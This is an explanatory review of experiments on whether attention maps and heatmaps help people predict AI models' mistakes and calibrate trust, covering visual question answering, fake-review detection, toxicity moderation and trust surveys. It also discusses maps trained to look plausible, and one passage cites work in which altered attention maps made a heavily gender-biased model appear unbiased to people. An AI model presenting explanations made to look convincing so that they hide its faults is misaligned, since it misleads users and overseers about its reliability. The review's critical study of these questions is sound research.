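In a hypothetical example, a person uses attention maps to predict whether a model's answers are right. If the maps are relevant for 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, her predictions are correct 50% of the time, no better than chance. Worse-looking maps that are relevant for 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones raise her accuracy to 60%. Training maps to resemble human attention makes them relevant more often for both right and wrong answers, so it can make them more convincing while removing any information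 they gave about whether the model is right.

The size of the gap between the generated map and the best head is uncertain because their scores are swapped between two of the paper's tables. The demo describes the generated map as nearly always relevant, even when the model is wrong, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

This result is a problem for anyone who evaluates attention maps by comparing them with human gaze, as researchers in radiology sometimes do. The more closely a model's maps match an expert's gaze on every case, the less they help an expert tell which cases the model got wrong.

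### Adding a map of likely errors

Ray and colleagues' solution was to show people a second heatmap, which they call an error map. They trained another network to predict whether the question-answering model would be right, then used Grad-CAM to find the regions that contributed to a prediction of failure. The error map is therefore an attribution heatmap of this second network, while the attention map beside it concerns the question-answering model.

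People are meant to compare the error map with the attention map. If the error map is blank, or marks regions the model didn't attend to, the answer is probably right. If it strongly marks the region the model attended to, the answer is probably wrong. A person can therefore tell from the two maps that the model has found the umbrella but is likely to get its colour wrong, which an attention map alone can't show.

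The benefit was small. XAITK's *Generating Error Maps and Evaluating Attention and Error Maps*, a page from a collection of software tools for explainable AI, reports that people's accuracy rose from 57% to 60% when they saw both maps. The paper's abstract, however, puts the improvement at 30%, and the text doesn't explain how the researchers calculated this. Three points can sound more or less impressive depending on the comparison:

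- Relative to the original 57%, accuracy rose by about 5%.
- Of the 43 wrong predictions in every 100, people avoided 3, or about 7%.
- The lead over tossing a coin grew from 7 points to 10, or by about 40%.

Only the last calculation gives a figure near 30%. However the gain is calculated, a person with both maps still misjudges the model about 40 times in 100. An experiment with 14 people per condition would probably have missed a gain of this size.

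It is also unclear why the warning should be a picture. The error map comes from a network that predicts failure, and that network could instead output the probability that the model is wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already suggested this in 2017, after their failure predictor reached 81%. A picture might still be worth adding if it helped people understand which part of the image was causing the difficulty. To find out, researchers would have to compare the error map with the probability alone, using the same predictor for both.

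XAITK also offers an automatic score that estimates how helpful a map will be. A map scores well if it marks the regions people consider relevant when the model is right, or the regions likely to have caused the error when the model is wrong. XAITK reports that this score predicts users' accuracy better than similarity to human attention does, but still treats tests on people as the standard.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

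Some experiments have had better results. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 people to predict, over more than 10,000 trials, whether a model would answer correctly. They left out yes-or-no and counting questions. After each prediction, all participants saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers, so even the control group could learn from experience.

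Six groups of 15 people took part. The control group saw no explanations. One group saw attention maps, another saw maps that marked whole objects, and a third saw labelled boxes, relationships between objects and a short text, all selected using the attention weights. A fourth could redraw the attention map and see how the answer changed. The last group saw every kind of explanation.

All the groups that saw explanations predicted the model's correctness better than the control group. When these groups were combined, the improvement was statistically significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). Improvement at predicting mistakes is more useful, since people tend to expect too much of these models.

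People who predict failure more often will catch more failures, so greater pessimism could explain some of the improvement. But people's overall accuracy also rose, and indiscriminate pessimism would raise it only if the model was wrong more often than right. The control group also had more practice, with about 275 trials per person compared with 56 to 122 in the other groups, which should have favoured the control group if anything.

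A more serious problem is that the researchers compared thousands of trials with a chi-squared test, which assumes the trials are independent. The trials came from 15 people per group, and trials by the same person have a lot in common, so the results are less certain than the p-values indicate.

People also rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their prediction. Those who gave higher ratings predicted better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. This would make sense if people rated an explanation as helpful when it looked sensible, and took a sensible explanation as a sign that the answer would be right. The result fits Ray and colleagues' finding about relevance. It also means that asking users whether they like an explanation can't show whether it protects them from the model's mistakes.

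The group that could redraw the attention map was more confident than the other explanation groups, which Alipour and colleagues interpret as a sign that the interaction builds trust. But the group was also less accurate on average, so any added trust did not come with better understanding.

*Multimodal Explanations* by Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) reports an even larger improvement. Their system answers a question about a photograph, writes a sentence to justify the answer and marks the evidence in the photograph. People had to guess whether each answer was right, and half were. They guessed correctly 57.5% of the time without an explanation, 61.5% with sentences from a version of the system that had no attention maps, and 70.0% with the full system's sentence and map. For photographs of people's activities, the figures were 51.5%, 76.5% and 80.5%.

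But the participants could see the correct answer while they guessed. If it was "mowing lawn" and the system's sentence was about riding a bicycle, they would know the system was wrong. The sentence revealed the system's hidden answer, which explains why it helped so much with activities. In practice, someone who already knows the correct answer doesn't need the system to provide one.

The maps' effect is hard to isolate because no group saw maps alone. Removing the attention step also made the system's sentences worse, so the last few points could come from better sentences. The maps showed the attention of the part of the system that writes justifications, which differed from the attention of the part that answers questions. The experiment is good evidence that a justification can reveal an answer, but weak evidence that attention maps help people predict errors.

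### Knowing what a model is good at

Attention maps might help people learn which kinds of question a model handles well, even if they don't help people predict individual mistakes. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two models, one that resembled the model in the 90-person study and one that used the more modern BERT.

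Each participant saw 100 questions in blocks of four. Each block had one question about an action, one about an attribute such as colour, one about an object and one about a quantity. After each block, participants ranked the four questions by how well the model seemed to understand them. Everyone saw the model's top five answers and its confidence. Half of the participants also saw real attention weights, averaged over 12 heads in the BERT model. The researchers measured the correlation between people's rankings and the ranking by the model's actual accuracy. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

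| Model | Correlation without maps | Correlation with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| BERT model | 0.611 | 0.921 |

The improvement was not significant for the older model (p = 0.07), but it was very large for the BERT model (p < 0.0000001). The BERT result is the clearest sign in these experiments that people can learn something about a model from its real attention weights.

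These results are tentative because each group had only 10 people. The group that saw the BERT model without maps did unusually badly, worse than the equivalent group for the older model, which makes the maps look more helpful. People also ranked only four kinds of question, so swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking would lower a rank correlation from 1 to 0.8. The tiny p-value was probably calculated as if successive blocks were independent, although the same 10 people did the ranking in every block.

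Even if the result is right, it doesn't contradict the null result of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, because knowing what a model is good at may not help anyone predict its mistakes. The BERT model was right on 88% of questions about actions, 87% about attributes, 72% about objects and 60% about numbers. A participant who knew only these figures should still predict success every time, since success is more likely than failure for every kind of question. She would be right 77% of the time, as would someone who had never seen a map and always predicted success.

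The knowledge would help slightly more with the older model, which got only 46% of the counting questions right. She should predict failure on those questions, which would raise her accuracy from 66% to 68%. Better knowledge of a model's strengths could be more useful outside the experiment, where people can choose which questions to ask and which answers to check.

Mistakes get harder to predict as models improve. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' model was right on 58% of the questions in the failure-prediction task, so a suspicious-looking map would justify predicting failure only if it were at least about 1.4 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones (58/42). For a model that is right 95% of the time, it would have to be 19 times as common (95/5). A weaker signal can still be a useful reason to check an answer if missing an error is much worse than checking unnecessarily.

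## Studies that ask people how much they trust the model

Predicting a model's mistakes tests what people know about the model. To measure their attitude towards it, researchers usually ask them directly.

### What a trust questionnaire measures

A trust questionnaire is a list of words or statements that people rate. Maehigashi and colleagues used two, one for each kind of trust they distinguish. Cognitive trust is the expectation that the AI will do its job well. Participants rated, from 0 to 7, how well eight words, such as "reliable", "predictable" and "competent", described the AI. Emotional trust is how comfortable a person feels with the AI. For this, participants rated the words "secure", "comfortable" and "content" from 1 to 7. The two can differ, as when a passenger knows that flying is safe but still feels nervous.

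Questionnaires can detect unease before it changes what people do. But a trust score doesn't show whether the trust is deserved, since 5 out of 7 may be too high for one model and too low for another. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find, especially if a coloured attention map appears beside every answer.

Some people may not think of an AI as something to trust or distrust. Maehigashi and colleagues let participants tick a box if a word in the trust questionnaire did not apply to the AI. On at least one occasion, 21 of the 230 people who passed the attention checks in their main experiment ticked it for all eight words, and the researchers excluded them. A questionnaire without that box would have recorded a trust score for them anyway.

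### Heatmaps presented as the AI's attention

Maehigashi and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM heatmaps, presented as the AI's attention, affect these two kinds of trust. Each participant did one of two tasks that require no medical training. In obesity screening, they judged whether a body in a picture was normal or obese. In drowsiness detection, they judged from a picture of the face whether a person was awake or drowsy.

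For each task, the researchers trained one network to produce maps that people could understand and another to produce maps that they couldn't. Their networks had tended to rely on marginal details, so they removed the backgrounds from the pictures for the first kind of network. In a preliminary experiment, 129 people each looked at 100 heatmaps and rated, from 1 to 5, how well they could interpret the AI's decision from each one. The researchers kept the 50 best-rated maps from the first kind of network and the 50 worst-rated maps from the second. The two sets differed more for drowsiness than for obesity (a partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, of 0.25 against 0.07).

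Participants were much more accurate at obesity screening than at drowsiness detection. They also outperformed the networks at both tasks, so they had good reason not to follow the networks too readily.

The main experiment had 209 participants, who each judged 50 pictures and filled in both questionnaires after every ten. Some saw the more interpretable maps, some the less interpretable ones and some no maps. Some decided whether to delegate each case before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw the answer first and accepted or rejected it. In half of the conditions, participants also saw a sentence about the AI's purpose. With two tasks, this made 24 combinations, with about nine people in each.

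The clearest results came from drowsiness detection, when participants accepted or rejected the AI's answers. Displaying a map had a negative effect on both cognitive and emotional trust, but the map's interpretability had a positive effect. The researchers suggest that people look for a justification when they can't easily tell whether the AI is right. In obesity screening, participants could usually see the right answer, so they may have paid little attention to the maps.

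The sentence about the AI's purpose raised cognitive trust when people accepted or rejected answers about obesity, but lowered it when they delegated drowsiness detection cases.

### Which task showed an effect?

The paper is inconsistent about the delegation version of the experiment. The results section reports that showing a map lowered emotional trust in obesity screening and that more interpretable maps raised it. But the discussion mentions effects of the maps only in drowsiness detection, and gives a reason why interpretability had no effect in obesity screening. Maehigashi and colleagues' preprint has the same inconsistency.

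The researchers probably wrote "obesity screening" twice where they meant "drowsiness detection". When they summarize the interpretability results in the results section, they report partial support in the delegation version of drowsiness detection, which makes sense only if the effect occurred there. But when they summarize the results on displaying a map, they report no effect in the delegation version of either task, which contradicts the effect they had just reported, whichever task they meant. The findings about accepting and rejecting answers are more dependable because the paper reports them consistently.

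### Did the maps lower trust overall?

It would be easy to conclude that people who saw maps trusted the AI less than people who didn't. The analysis doesn't show this, because it estimated the effect of displaying a map and the effect of its interpretability together. Leaving out the other factors, the model has this form:

trust = baseline + b × D + c × I

D is 1 if the participant saw maps and 0 otherwise. I is the average interpretability rating of the maps, or 0 if the participant saw none. The finding that displaying a map lowers trust means that b is negative. But b is the effect of a map with an interpretability rating of 0, and no map could have that rating because the scale starts at 1. The effect of a real map is b + c × I.

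Suppose, with made-up numbers, that b is −1 and c is 0.4. A map rated 1.5 would lower trust by 0.4 points, a map rated 2.5 would leave it unchanged, and a map rated 3.5 would raise it by 0.4 points. So the finding is compatible with highly rated maps raising trust, and even with maps raising trust on average.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the sample sizes. Maehigashi and colleagues analysed each task and each version separately. Each analysis had 249 to 274 observations but only about 50 people, because every round of questionnaires counted as a separate observation. Five ratings by one person are much less informative than one rating each by five people. They also changed their statistical model after the original one failed to fit the data, so another experiment would need to confirm the results.

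If the results hold up, people may have had good reason to lose trust, because the less interpretable maps came from networks whose training made them more likely to rely on irrelevant details.

Surprisingly, people with higher cognitive trust in the drowsiness detection task delegated fewer cases to the AI and accepted fewer of its answers. The researchers had told participants that the AI would learn from their answers and become smarter, and they speculate that people who thought highly of it wanted to teach it more. If so, the instructions caused the result, and it may not apply to other systems, but it still shows that a higher score on a trust questionnaire doesn't guarantee more reliance.

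### Highlights that make no sense

With real networks, it is hard to separate people's reaction to a map from their reaction to the network behind it. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using a fake network and hand-drawn highlights.

In one study, 60 students saw 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. The labels were right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. One group saw no highlights. Another saw red boxes over features that identify the animal, such as its eyes, ears and snout. A third saw boxes over the background or over nondescript patches of fur. The students then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or highlights, and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. Finally, they estimated its accuracy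 as a percentage.

Students who had seen meaningless highlights expected the classifier to get fewer of the new photographs right than students in the other two groups did. Their percentage estimates were also significantly lower than those of the group without highlights. Meaningful highlights did not raise either measure compared with no highlights.

The students could tell cats from dogs, so they could see how often the labels were right. The highlights still changed their opinion of the classifier. Nourani and colleagues consider this a misjudgement, because the classifier was equally accurate with and without the highlights.

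The students may have been right, though, to expect more errors on new photographs after seeing highlights on the grass. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass around them could do well on 40 photographs and then fail on a dog indoors. Since there was no real classifier, nobody can check whether the students' predictions were too pessimistic.

The result seems to conflict with the experiment cited by Peters and colleagues, in which even random heatmaps increased trust. Perhaps people reject a meaningless map only if they know what a sensible one would look like, as almost everyone does for a picture of a cat.

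The experiment measured how accurate students thought the model was, which is only one part of trust. It was also too small, with about 20 students for each kind of highlight, to rule out that meaningful highlights moderately raise people's opinion of a model.

### Training maps to look right

If nonsensical attention maps lower people's trust, developers have an incentive to make their maps look sensible. They can do this by training a network's attention to match the words people consider important.

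Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a network to read a sentence and decide how one party in it feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, the important word is "respect". During training, they penalised the network when its attention weights didn't match the words that human annotators had marked. With this penalty, its accuracy at classifying feelings as positive, neutral or negative rose from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a collection of annotated news text.

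The researchers then showed crowdworkers pairs of real attention maps for the same sentence, one from the trained attention and one from the ordinary kind. In about 700 comparisons, the workers preferred the trained map 34.7% of the time and the ordinary one 18.0%, and the rest were draws. They considered 93.3% of the trained maps and 87.9% of the ordinary ones sensible, so people seem to accept most attention maps as reasonable explanations.

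To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and found the word whose removal lowered the network's confidence most. On MPQA, a person checking words in the trained maps from the largest attention weight down would have to check about 17 to reach that word. The words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, compared with about 50% for a random order. The maps the workers had preferred were therefore worse than chance at identifying the most influential word.

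The same training made the maps more faithful on a second collection of sentences, about whether one person or thing helps or harms another. When the network was right, the number of words to check fell from 8.5 to 2.0. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the results on the two collections differed because of the human annotations. Annotators had marked fewer than two words per sentence on average in the second collection but more than four in MPQA, some of which the network may not have needed. Training attention on human judgements can therefore make it more faithful, but people can't tell from the maps whether it has.

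Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared three ways to make attention more plausible in small recurrent networks. They trained the networks to concentrate attention on a few words, to match human annotations, or to match a simple rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives. Each method helped to some extent, but concentrating attention too strongly left only one or two words highlighted and made the predictions worse. Adding layers reduced plausibility with all three methods, so they doubted that attention in deep transformers would provide plausible explanations.

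Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, had more success with a transformer. They trained BERT to classify social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful, using this quantity, which training tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = classification loss + α × mismatch

The mismatch is the average squared difference between the attention weights and the annotators' marks on the words. The researchers set α, which controls how much the mismatch counts, to 10. They applied this penalty to only one of BERT's 144 heads and used the same head to produce the map.

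| | Ordinary BERT | BERT with trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| Match with words marked by people (higher is better) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Effect of removing the highlighted words (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Confidence lost when only the highlighted words remain (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

The plausibility score, listed first below accuracy, quadrupled. The two faithfulness scores, listed last, changed little. Removing the highlighted words affected the predictions slightly less than before, while the highlighted words alone supported the predictions slightly better. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the trained maps as more faithful, but only the second measure supports this when the maps are compared with ordinary BERT attention.

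They argue that such explanations can build users' trust. If the maps do, a content moderator would trust the model more mainly because its highlights look more human, since its accuracy and the faithfulness of its maps have changed little.

A plausible attention map can hide a serious fault in a model. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) found that people who saw altered attention maps judged a model to be free of gender bias when it was heavily biased.

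### What else shapes trust

Participants in these experiments had never used the model before and had nothing to lose if it was wrong. For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues instead interviewed 20 people who already used Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings.

The users considered the app trustworthy, but they still checked its suggestions before deciding whether to believe them. Those who knew more about birds were better able to do this. The users also said they would not use the app in some situations where a mistake could do serious harm. A single trust score would not show that the same person may trust the app on a walk but refuse to rely on it when more is at stake.

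The interviews suggest that a heatmap influences trust much less than other factors do, such as what a person already knows, how easily they can check the answer and what happens if it is wrong. A companion paper, *Help Me Help the AI*, reports that the users preferred explanations based on parts of the bird, which resemble how people explain an identification to each other.

Interviews with 20 people can't show how common these attitudes are or measure the effect of a heatmap. People who keep using an app are also likely to trust it more than those who have stopped using it.

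### The average effect across studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this correlation "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the main text. "Weak" is the better description, because explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.04).

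In an experiment where half of the participants see explanations and half don't, a correlation of 0.196 corresponds to a difference in reported trust of about 0.4 standard deviations between the groups. A randomly chosen participant who saw explanations would report more trust than a randomly chosen participant who didn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

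The results varied a lot between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38, so explanations may have almost no connection with trust in one setting and a fairly strong one in another. The confidence interval is narrower because it reflects only the uncertainty about the average correlation.

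The meta-analysis covers all kinds of explanation, so the average for heatmaps could be higher or lower. A correlation also doesn't always mean that explanations cause trust. When people rate both a system's explainability and their trust in it, those who simply like the system may give high marks for both.

Even so, the average is useful for judging the smaller experiments. Researchers need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Nourani and colleagues had about 20 for each kind of highlight, so they would probably have missed an average-sized benefit from meaningful highlights. They could detect the harm from meaningless highlights because it was larger.

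Reviews that count studies also report mixed results. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explainability. Several found that explanations increased trust and reliance, particularly when heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks. Others found no improvement in trust, and some found that explanations slowed people down or increased their mental effort. Among clinicians, 24 of the 33 assessments in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found increased trust or confidence. Such counts give small and large studies the same weight and don't show how large the effects were.

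Adding text to a visual explanation may raise trust further. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw visual explanations of AI decisions either alone or with text written by a language model. On average, they reported better understanding and more trust with the text, and the gain in trust went along with the gain in understanding. Both were self-reported, so the text may have helped people understand the model or only made them feel that they did, and their trust could rise in either case. A substantial minority reported the same or less trust with the text.

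## Experiments in which people can follow or reject the model's advice

To see whether people act on a model's advice, researchers give them a task, show them the model's answer and record what they decide. Most of these experiments use text, so the heatmap is a set of highlighted words.

### Hotel reviews and random highlights

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Lai and Tan asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels from fakes written by other Turk workers. Each worker judged 20 reviews, and each version of the experiment had 80 workers. The model they could consult classified 87% of the reviews correctly.

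The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the model, using darker blue for larger weights. It didn't show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake".

| What workers saw besides the review | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
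| The answer and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

On their own, workers did little better than chance. A heatmap without the model's answer helped slightly. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain came from the three practice reviews, one of which was a fake with many highlighted uses of "my". One worker reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

Lai and Tan also measured how often workers gave the same answer as the model. They call this "trust", but it measures reliance. Workers who saw the heatmap agreed with the model 78.7% of the time. Another group saw the model's answer with randomly chosen words highlighted, and agreed 73.4% of the time. Both groups agreed with the model significantly more often than workers who saw only its answer. Peters and colleagues were probably referring to this experiment when they wrote that random heatmaps can increase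 trust.

Real highlights were significantly more persuasive than random ones. Lai and Tan conclude that workers got some useful information from the real highlights, though these may just have looked more sensible. Judging from the accuracy figures, workers who saw only the model's answer agreed with it roughly 65% of the time. Random highlights therefore raised agreement by more than half as much as real ones did, so much of the effect did not depend on the highlights being informative.

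Workers who read a false statement that the model was only about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, also followed it more than workers who read nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the statement added that the model was right 5 times out of 10.

### More reliance without better detection of errors

The hotel experiment is good evidence that heatmaps can raise reliance. Accuracy also rose, but Lai and Tan's figures don't support the conclusion that heatmaps help people spot errors.

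Let r be the share of the model's right answers that workers followed, and w the share of its wrong answers that they followed. For the heatmap group,

0.87r + 0.13w = 0.787 (answers followed)

0.87r + 0.13(1 − w) = 0.725 (correct decisions)

Workers who saw a heatmap followed an estimated 79% of the model's right answers and 74% of its wrong ones. If they had followed 78.7% of each, with no ability to tell them apart, they would have scored 71.2%, so spotting errors added only about one point to their accuracy.

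The heatmap may even have increased overreliance. Lai and Tan report that every group followed right answers more often than wrong ones, so the group that saw only the model's answer followed at most about 66% of the wrong answers, compared with 74% in the heatmap group.

Accuracy rose anyway because blind reliance helps when the model is usually right, as in the example of the doctor and the 100 scans. Here, each extra percentage point of blind reliance adds about 0.74 points to accuracy.

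The difference between following right and wrong answers was statistically significant in only two groups, those who saw the true accuracy statement and those who saw random highlights. Such differences between groups could easily be due to chance, because the model was wrong on only about 13% of the reviews, which leaves roughly 200 judgements per group. The result therefore doesn't show that random highlights help people more than real ones.

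The model was a linear support vector machine, not a neural network. It gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in the review, so the highlighted words are the ones with the most influence on its answer. The workers' map was therefore more faithful than many attention maps, yet it didn't help them much with the model's errors. But the experiment can't show how people respond to attention weights.

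### Highlights from BERT's attention

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) used the same reviews to compare three kinds of highlights. One came from a linear model like the one in the earlier experiment. The other two came from BERT, one using LIME and the other using BERT's own attention weights. The attention highlights used the weights from the first token to the other words in BERT's last layer, averaged over 12 heads. Every method highlighted ten words.

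The experiment had 480 participants, 80 for each combination of highlighting method and training. Half of the groups first practised on ten reviews and saw the right answer, the model's answer and the highlights after each guess. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews with highlights but without the model's answer.

People were most accurate with highlights from the linear model, less accurate with LIME and least accurate with attention (p < 0.001 for all differences). Accuracy improved with practice for every method, but only to about 70%. The linear model's highlights were more useful than BERT's even though BERT itself was right on more of the reviews (90.9%, compared with 86.3% for the linear model).

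Attention was at a disadvantage in this comparison because its weights have no sign. Its highlights were all blue, while highlights from the linear model and LIME were red for "fake" and green for "genuine".

The colours of the highlights seem to matter a great deal. In another experiment with the linear model, people who had practised scored about 60% without highlights. Blue highlights made no significant difference, while red and green ones raised accuracy to about 70%. Showing the model's answer alongside the red and green highlights produced no further significant gain, probably because readers can guess the answer by comparing the amounts of red and green. People who did well with these highlights may therefore have been relying on the model's answer without seeing it.

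The comparison therefore shows that attention highlights were the least useful of the three, but not that attention picks worse words than LIME. A fairer test would have shown LIME's words in blue as well. The experiment also can't show whether attention highlights were better than none, because every group saw highlights. Nobody saw the model's answer, so the experiment measured how well people did the task, not how much they relied on BERT.

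### Advice from an unreliable model

When a model is far more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their accuracy. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) criticised experiments like Lai and Tan's for this reason. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, they gave people a model that was often wrong.

Their participants read comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and estimated what share of readers would find each one toxic, choosing among four ranges. To establish the right answers, the researchers had 54 other people rate each comment. The researchers chose many comments that the model had misjudged, and it was right on only 37.5% of the comments used. Participants knew that the model was "not entirely reliable".

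The highlights came from a type of neural attention that gives each word a weight of one or zero. One network selects which words to keep, and a second network makes the prediction from those words alone. The highlights therefore show the user the second network's entire input, which is not true of ordinary attention maps.

The experiment had 480 participants, 80 in each of six groups. The main results were:

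| What people saw besides the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments judged toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

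Seeing the prediction raised agreement with the model by about 10 points. Adding highlights to the prediction changed neither agreement nor accuracy. The researchers chose a sample size that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in accuracy, so a large benefit is unlikely. Highlighting only the most toxic passage did no better, nor did highlighting individual words that a simple model associated with toxicity.

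This conflicts with Lai and Tan's finding that highlights raise reliance. One likely reason is that people are bad at detecting fake reviews and have little else to base a judgment on, whereas most people have their own opinion about whether a comment is offensive. The warning about the model may also have made the highlights less persuasive.

The highlights did change which mistakes people made. When shown without a prediction, they made people miss more toxic comments and mistake fewer harmless ones for toxic, and both changes were significant. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked problems elsewhere in the comment.

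When the network predicted that a comment was harmless, it highlighted few or no words because it had detected nothing toxic to mark. People questioned these predictions less than predictions of toxicity, where they could read the highlighted words and disagree. They seem to have treated a blank map as evidence that the comment contained nothing toxic. For a moderator whose main worry is missing abuse, wrongly accepting that a comment is harmless does more harm than wrongly accepting that it is toxic.

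The clearest benefit of highlights was speed. Showing a prediction without them slowed people down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own view. Adding highlights removed the delay.

### When people and the model are equally good

An experiment that tests explanations should ideally use a model about as accurate as the people it advises. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight earlier results in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In every case, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. In Lai and Tan's experiment, for instance, the best group scored 74.6% and the model 87%.

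Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so people would gain little on yes-or-no questions by always following its advice. When a person and a model disagree on such a question, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of their disagreements, so switching to the model's answer helps only if the person can tell when the model is right. In Lai and Tan's experiment, by contrast, the model would have been right in about 86% of disagreements if its errors were unrelated to the workers'.

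The study's 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, with highlighted words as explanations, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with written explanations. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence.

On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people alone or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing only the AI's confidence. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

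A pilot study with 150 workers and a linear model suggests one reason. Some workers saw highlights only for the sentiment the model had predicted. If a beer review began with praise and ended with a complaint, they could read the highlighted praise, agree with "positive" and stop. Others saw highlights for both sentiments, in different colours. They were less likely to accept wrong answers, but did worse overall than those who saw one colour.

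The researchers then showed evidence for both answers only when the AI was unsure. This seemed to move people's reliance in the right direction, but it didn't significantly improve their decisions. An ordinary attention map can't show separate evidence for each answer, because a network normally uses the same attention weights to score every possible answer.

### Does a heatmap make checking easier?

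Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggest a reason for such disappointing results. They argue that people weigh the effort of thinking about a task against what they expect to gain from it. A person who makes the effort can do the task herself or check the AI's answer, perhaps using its explanation. Overreliance should fall if the explanation makes checking much easier. But if using the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, it gives her no new reason to check, and overreliance should stay the same.

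This fits the hotel experiment, where workers had little reason to make an effort. Lai and Tan paid them an extra two cents for each correct answer. Since the model was wrong 13% of the time, a worker who caught every error would have earned only about a quarter of a cent more per review than one who always followed the model.

The heatmap didn't make checking much easier either. "Chicago" was one of the words that the model associated with fake reviews. Lai, Liu and Tan think that people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention more specific places. A reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted would need to know about this pattern and judge whether it applies to the review. Lai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had practised with highlighted examples. All of them were confused about why the model had chosen those words, and they made up their own reasons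 to help them remember.

A heatmap is more helpful when it highlights evidence that people can judge for themselves. If a model labels a comment toxic and highlights an insult, a moderator can read the insult and decide. That may be why highlights saved time in Carton and colleagues' experiment. But if the model labels a comment harmless, no highlight can show that toxic language is absent, so she still has to read the whole comment. The same difficulty would arise with a scan that a model labels healthy.

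Helping people find the evidence for a model's prediction quickly doesn't always help them judge whether the prediction is right. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, asked 30 people to check whether a linear model had assigned medical articles to the right topics. Half of its assignments were wrong. Showing people the model's confidence and highlighted sentences improved their opinion of the system and the task, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The task was difficult partly because people had to understand technical terms and decide how much a topic such as "immunology" should cover, which highlights don't explain.

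### Highlights on a language model's answers

Heatmaps should work well for questions about a short passage, because the answer is in the text and a good highlight can lead the reader to it. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested this with 136 people. Each person read eight questions, each with a passage and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

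Most of the answers came from BERT. Some participants saw attribution heatmaps for these answers, made with Integrated Gradients or a version of LRP adapted to transformers. The researchers chose these methods over attention weights because of the dispute about whether attention is an explanation. Another group saw passages that people had highlighted to justify their own answers, some of which were also wrong. All participants believed that the answers and highlights came from an AI.

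| Highlights | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 80.8% |
| None | 79.2% |
| LRP | 72.5% |
| Made by people | 71.9% |
| Only the answer itself, marked in the passage | 71.7% |

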